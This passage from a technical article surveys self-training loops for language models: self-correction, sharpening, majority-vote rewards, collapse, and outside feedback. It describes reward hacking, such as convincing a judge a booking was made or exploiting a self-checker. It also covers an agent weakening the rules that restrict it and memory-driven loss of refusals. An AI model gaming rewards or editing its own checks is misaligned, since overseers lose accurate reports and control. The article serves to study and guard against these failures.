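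Repeating the process brought quickly diminishing returns. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the gap shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds for Qwen-1.5 models with 7 billion to 72 billion weights. The chance of finding at least one correct answer among many attempts also fell, apparently because the trained models had stopped producing some rare correct answers.

### Asking a model to think again

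In a simpler loop, the model reviews its answer for mistakes and answers again, with no change to its weights. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) tested this without telling the model whether its first answer was right. GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and to 89.0% after two. Some earlier experiments had found gains, but they had used the correct answers to decide when to stop, so the model revised only its wrong answers.

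When a highly accurate model reviews its own answers, it has more correct answers to spoil than wrong ones to fix. At 95.5% accuracy, spoiling one in every 21 correct answers would cancel the benefit of fixing every wrong one.

The models in that study are old. Current reasoning models routinely check and revise their work before answering, but they learned much of this through training that rewarded correct answers, so outside feedback has shaped their self-checking even when none is available during use. Their checks also have limits. In the *Contextual Drag* experiments, earlier failed attempts lowered models' accuracy even when the models had correctly identified them as wrong.

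### Sharpening what the model already prefers

A model that trains on its own outputs can't gain new information from them. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) explain how it can still improve. A model can easily calculate how probable a given answer is, but finding its most probable answer may require searching an enormous number of texts. Training can do some of this search in advance by moving probability towards answers the model already rates highly, which they call sharpening.

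In their simplest version, the model's grade for an answer y to a question x is the logarithm of the probability it gives that answer:

r(y | x) = ln π_base(y | x)

One training method samples many answers to each question, keeps the one with the highest grade and fine-tunes the model on it. Another uses reinforcement learning with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the original model, the same trade-off as in DPO. The ideal result is

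π(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x) × exp(r(y | x) ÷ β) = π_base(y | x)^(1 + 1/β)

So sharpening raises every probability to a power and rescales the results to add up to 1. For a question with three possible answers, treating each as a single text, this gives:

| Penalty | Right answer | Common wrong answer | Rare wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 45% | 15% |
| β = 1 | 42% | 53% | 6% |
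| β = 0.25 | 36% | 64% | 0.3% |
| β close to 0 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Mild sharpening helps a little by removing the rare mistake, but stronger sharpening also removes the right answer. The method's success depends on whether the model's most probable answer tends to be correct. Huang, Block and colleagues found that it often was. Choosing the most probable of 50 sampled answers frequently beat the usual shortcut of picking the most probable next word at each step, and fine-tuning on the chosen answers also improved performance.

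### Training on a wrong majority

Majority voting is a popular way to grade answers without an answer key. The model answers each question many times, and every answer that matches the most common one receives a reward of 1.

Suppose the model from the table answers 20 times and gives the right answer 8 times, the common wrong answer 9 times and the rare wrong answer 3 times. Under group-relative training, each copy of the common wrong answer gets an advantage of +1.11. Each of the other 11 answers gets −0.90, so training discourages the right answer as much as the rare wrong one.

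The right answer could still win a vote by luck. It would win about 40% of the time with 20 answers per vote and ties broken at random, but only about 4% of the time with 1,000 answers. Collecting more answers per vote therefore makes a wrong label more likely.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out where this leads. If training ran to its optimum after each vote, a majority answer with probability p would move to

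p × e^(1/β) ÷ (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

With β = 1, the wrong answer in the example would rise from 45% to 69%, 86% and 94% over three rounds, while the right answer would fall from 40% to 23%, 10% and 4%. Real updates change the probabilities less than this, but He and colleagues prove that the policy still converges on the first majority answer if that answer keeps winning the majority vote and every update makes it more likely.

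They also trained a small Qwen3 model on 25 maths problems, one at a time, rewarding confidence instead of agreement. Its top answer switched between right and wrong on only three of them. On the other 22, training made the model more certain of its existing answer.

### Early gains on thousands of problems

Training without outside feedback is more promising when a model trains on many problems together. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) applied majority voting to Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Each update used 16 problems with 32 answers per problem. They tested the model on three sets of competition problems that it had not trained on.

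With two of the three training sets, the model matched the best results of training on correct answers. With the third, DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, it at first improved as fast as a model trained on correct answers and reached about 75% of that model's final performance. With all three sets, peak accuracy was roughly double the original model's.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains why this works so well even though wrong votes strengthen wrong answers. Each update combines the changes from every problem in a batch, and all of them act on the same weights. In batches of 64 to 128 problems, a problem's own contribution made up less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem, so a single wrong label does little damage. Many wrong labels do serious damage only if they push the weights in a common direction. 256 pushes in the same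 direction add up to 256 times the strength of one, but pushes in unrelated directions mostly cancel, so 256 of them add up to only about 16 times.

Across five models, the errors from wrong votes were about as unrelated as errors from random rewards. Wilson and colleagues then deliberately flipped some of the correct labels. Flipping 20% at random left the expected direction of the update unchanged, but choosing the 20% by answer length reduced the update's similarity to the correct direction from 1 to 0.29. Flipping 31% this way reduced it to −0.13, so the update pointed slightly the wrong way.

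One mistake that a judge keeps repeating could harm an agent trained on its verdicts more than a larger number of scattered mistakes.

Wilson and colleagues also compared full training runs on Qwen3-4B-Base. After 20 updates, accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, had risen by:

| Measured on | Trained on votes | Trained on correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| A single answer | 23.7 points | 26.2 points |
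| The majority of 64 answers | 2.6 points | 9.9 points |

Voting produced 90% of the gain in single answers, but only about a quarter of the gain in majority answers. As expected from sharpening, the model mostly learned to give in one attempt the answer it previously needed a vote to reach.

But of 66 hard problems where the original model's majority answer was wrong, 13 had a correct majority after training, about three times as many as expected by chance. The model had not trained on these problems, so it must have learned something from other problems that carried over. The runs were short and used a single model. The model's outputs became much more random after update 15, and Wilson and colleagues did not study what happened after that.

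### How training exploits a flawed reward

Longer training on votes often makes a model worse. On DAPO, Shafayat and colleagues' model peaked after 400 to 600 updates and then collapsed. Agreement among its answers jumped as accuracy fell. By the end, the model was writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question.

The reward measures agreement among the model's own answers, so the surest way to maximize it is to give the same answer to every problem. In an example from *Co-rewarding* (2025), a model trained on votes reasoned correctly through a problem but still gave "0" as its final answer.

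A shortcut can spread without the model planning it, because it gets rewarded more often than honest work. Suppose 1% of attempts use a shortcut that always earns the reward, while honest attempts earn it half the time, and each round of training makes rewarded attempts 1.5 times as likely relative to unrewarded ones. The shortcut then grows by a factor of 1.5 per round and honest work by an average of 1.25, so the odds of using the shortcut rise by 20% each round. After about 25 rounds, half of all attempts use it. For most of that time, the shortcut is rare enough to miss in a small sample of attempts.

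The same process occurs wherever the reward differs from what people want. If an agent earns a reward whenever a judge believes it has made a booking, it can get better at making bookings or at convincing the judge that it has made them, and training reinforces whichever earns more reward.

### Is collapse inevitable?

A study by He and colleagues compared voting with four rewards for confidence on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. All five raised accuracy at first, but nearly every setting tested eventually made the model worse, and even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 updates. A reward for the total probability of an answer produced very short answers, because every extra word lowers the total. Rewards for average certainty per word led to repetition, because a repeated phrase is easy to predict.

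Confidence rewards also failed to produce sustained improvement in programming. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on 6,753 programming problems, using either test results or one of four measures of the model's confidence as the reward. With the best confidence reward, the model scored 16.6% on the LiveCodeBench benchmark after 30 updates, above the 15.4% it reached after 100 updates with test results. But performance then stalled or declined under all four confidence rewards, falling to 9.3% under the worst. By update 100, the average answer from the models trained on confidence had shrunk from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049, compared with about 5,300 for the model trained on test results. Starting with confidence rewards and then switching to test results was no better than using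 test results throughout.

The results conflict on which reward is safest. Self-certainty, which rewards a model for concentrating its probability on a few possible next words, was among the slowest to degrade in He and colleagues' maths experiments but declined most in Jin and colleagues' programming experiments. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026), it collapsed in every setting tested. A reward's stability on one task is therefore not a good reason to choose it for another.

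The starting model seems to matter more. In Rahman and colleagues' experiments, only Qwen models with extra maths training improved through voting. A Llama model with 3 billion weights made substantial gains only after the researchers had trained it on worked reasoning, and it did best when they had also trained it on 52 billion tokens of maths text. The loop then ran without labels, but it relied on a great deal of outside information from that earlier training.

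Some restrictions on the training data delay or prevent collapse. Shafayat and colleagues trained on the third of the DAPO dataset on which the model's answers agreed most often, and the model kept improving over three passes through the data. He and colleagues found that training on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable for 600 updates, while training on 512 or more led to collapse. Performance on other problems improved even when the majority answer to the 32 training problems was almost always wrong.

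Repeating a few problems is safer than training on thousands, even though Wilson and colleagues recommend fresh and varied problems to keep errors from accumulating. This is probably because the model soon gives the same answer each time it tries a problem from a small set. Every answer then earns the same reward, so the training signal disappears before the model has changed much. A large set keeps supplying problems on which the model's answers differ, and training on these keeps pushing it towards a shortcut that works on every problem.

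Shafayat and colleagues froze the labels by taking all the votes from the original model before training, which made training more stable and gave similar accuracy. But Wilson and colleagues found that such labels carried much less of the useful training signal than votes from the current model. Frozen labels may therefore suit a short, cautious run better than a long one.

### Loops that let in a little of the world

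The best case for self-improvement comes from systems that need no human grades but still learn something from outside the model.

*Absolute Zero* (2025) has a model invent programming problems, solve them and train on the results. According to He and colleagues, a program called an executor runs the code to produce the reference solutions, and tests provide the only reward. No person writes a problem or an answer. The executor runs each program correctly even when the model is confidently wrong about what the program does.

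R-Zero also has a model invent its own problems, but it has no executor to check the answers. It rewards the problem-writer for questions that leave the solver about 50% certain, and grades the solver by majority vote. Problems at this level of difficulty are useful, but the vote is least reliable on them, and nothing outside the model corrects it. In Absolute Zero, the executor checks each answer. That doesn't show whether a problem is worth solving, though, and few tasks outside programming can be checked by running code.

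*Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) is closer to web and tool use. At each step of an expert demonstration, the agent tries some actions of its own and records how the environment responds. It then learns to predict those responses, or to explain why the expert's action was better than its own. The method needs no reward, so it can be used on websites that never report success. But the agent still learns which actions were good from the expert's choices, and what its own actions did from the environment's responses. For example, an agent that tries the wrong date filter sees the wrong list of tables, even if nobody scores the attempt.

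ACE, which lost much less without labels on AppWorld than on financial filings, fits the same pattern, because AppWorld still returned error messages.

He and colleagues also tested a loop that relied less on outside feedback. Qwen3 models had to combine given numbers to reach a target, then check their own solutions. Checking a solution is easier than finding one because it takes a single calculation rather than a search. At around update 200, the model began to exploit its own checker, and the checks became less accurate. They later recovered, and accuracy on the task kept rising. A version trained to follow instructions improved from just over 60% to more than 80%. The model can use its own verdict here because arithmetic leaves little room for opinion, unlike judging whether a customer wanted the cheaper flight.

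| Loop | What the model supplies | What comes from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | Answers and labels | The problems |
| R-Zero | Problems, answers and labels | Almost nothing after the starting model |
| Number puzzles with self-checking | Answers and verdicts | The puzzles, with an exact rule for success |
| Absolute Zero | Problems and answers | The results of running code |
| Early Experience | Alternative actions | Expert demonstrations and the environment's responses |

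### A theorem about agents that change themselves

Another problem is that an agent that can rewrite its prompts, tools or code can keep trying changes until one happens to do well on a fixed set of tests. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) ask when such an agent can still learn something that holds for new cases.

They make several assumptions:

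- All examples come independently from one fixed distribution.
- The training examples and the validation examples, which decide whether to accept a change, are separate.
- The error on any example lies between 0 and 1.
- The agent changes one aspect of itself at a time.
- The question is how much data the agent needs, not how much computing time.

They measure flexibility by the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that a family of predictors can label in every possible way. Rules that divide a line at one point, with either label on either side, have a VC dimension of 2. Polynomials of a higher degree can divide the line at more points, which raises the VC dimension.

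The relevant family includes every predictor the agent could reach by changing itself, not just its current one. By the theorem, an agent can learn reliably under every possible distribution of examples if and only if this family has a finite VC dimension. If the agent can make itself more flexible without limit, no fixed amount of data is enough in the worst case, even if each change improved its score.

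Wang and colleagues propose two gates for accepting a change. The new version must stay within a family whose flexibility has a fixed limit K, chosen before anyone looks at the validation data. Its validation error must also fall by at least

2ε + τ

where ε is the largest likely difference between validation error and true error for any predictor in the family. Both the old and the new version could be misjudged by ε, so a change that passes really does reduce the true error by at least τ. This also limits the number of changes. If an agent starts with 30% errors, the family's best predictor makes 10%, and τ is two points, the agent can accept at most ten.

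The drawback is that the test is demanding. Up to a constant, ε is √((K + ln(1/δ)) ÷ n), where n is the number of validation examples and δ is the accepted risk of error. With K = 100, n = 10,000 and δ = 5%, ε is about 10 points. To pass, a change would have to reduce measured error by more than 20 points, which few useful changes would do.

The theorem is more a worst-case warning than a forecast. Large neural networks are extremely flexible by this measure, yet they still learn well from real data. An agent's tasks are rarely independent samples from a fixed distribution, particularly if its own actions affect what it sees next. The result also gives little support to a closed loop, because the validation test needs correct labels and would be the first gate to fail without outside information.

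The guarantee no longer holds if the agent can edit the gates. Wang and colleagues note that an agent seeking a higher score may have a reason to weaken the rule that restricts it, so something outside the agent needs to protect the rule.

### Losing safety along the way

Performance can also improve while an agent becomes less safe. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) examines agents that change through training, stored memories, new tools or new workflows. In one test, after a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B accumulated memories of its own work, its refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%.

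An agent can learn bad behavior from its own history without an attacker planting anything there. A store of successful coding tasks contains many examples of carrying out requests and few of refusing them, so an agent that imitates its history may well become more compliant. A customer-service agent could similarly learn that refunds lead to high ratings and start offering them to customers who never asked. In both cases, the score that guides the learning doesn't measure the behavior that is getting worse, so a held-out test of ordinary tasks wouldn't reveal the problem either.

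### Warning signs and when to stop

The clearest sign of trouble is a rising self-score with a flat or falling score on held-out tasks. Detecting this requires only a small number of correct labels. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of the DAPO dataset, about 174 problems, and used them to stop training near the point where accuracy on the other tests peaked.

Signs that need no labels can give extra warning, though each can mislead:

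| Sign | Example | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Much shorter answers | A fall of more than 85% in Jin and colleagues' experiments | A model may have become more efficient |
| Repeated text | At least 17 times as much repetition with the same confidence rewards | Some shortcuts produce no repetition |
| One final answer to many different questions | Shafayat and colleagues' model after its collapse | It appears late, when the damage is done |
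| Less varied answers | Song and colleagues' loss of rare correct answers | Diversity can stay high in a failing model |

Diversity needs the most careful interpretation. Rahman and colleagues' Llama models gave more varied answers than the Qwen models but improved less, because many of their correct answers came with reasoning that did not support them. Randomness is also hard to interpret. It fell before collapse in He and colleagues' experiments, but Shafayat and colleagues' model ended up producing nearly random text, so a sudden change in either direction is a reason to read some outputs.

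A workable set of rules is:

1. Before training, set aside a few hundred labelled tasks for deciding when to stop, and a separate set for the final result. The best of many saved versions will look better than it is on the tasks used to choose it.
2. Include requests the agent should refuse, and actions it should take only with permission. Run these alongside the ordinary tasks at every check.
3. Save a copy of the model and its stored lessons at each check, and keep the tests and stopping rules where the agent can't edit them.
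4. Pause if the self-score rises over two checks in a row while the held-out score does not, or if average answer length halves. Read a sample of attempts before continuing.
5. Stop if the held-out score falls below its best value by more than its margin of error, or if the agent gets clearly worse at refusing harmful requests. Go back to the last copy that passed both tests.

With 174 tasks and one attempt at each, the margin of error is about seven percentage points at a success rate of 50%. If no labelled tasks are available, the results of He and colleagues favour a short run on about a hundred problems over a long run on thousands.
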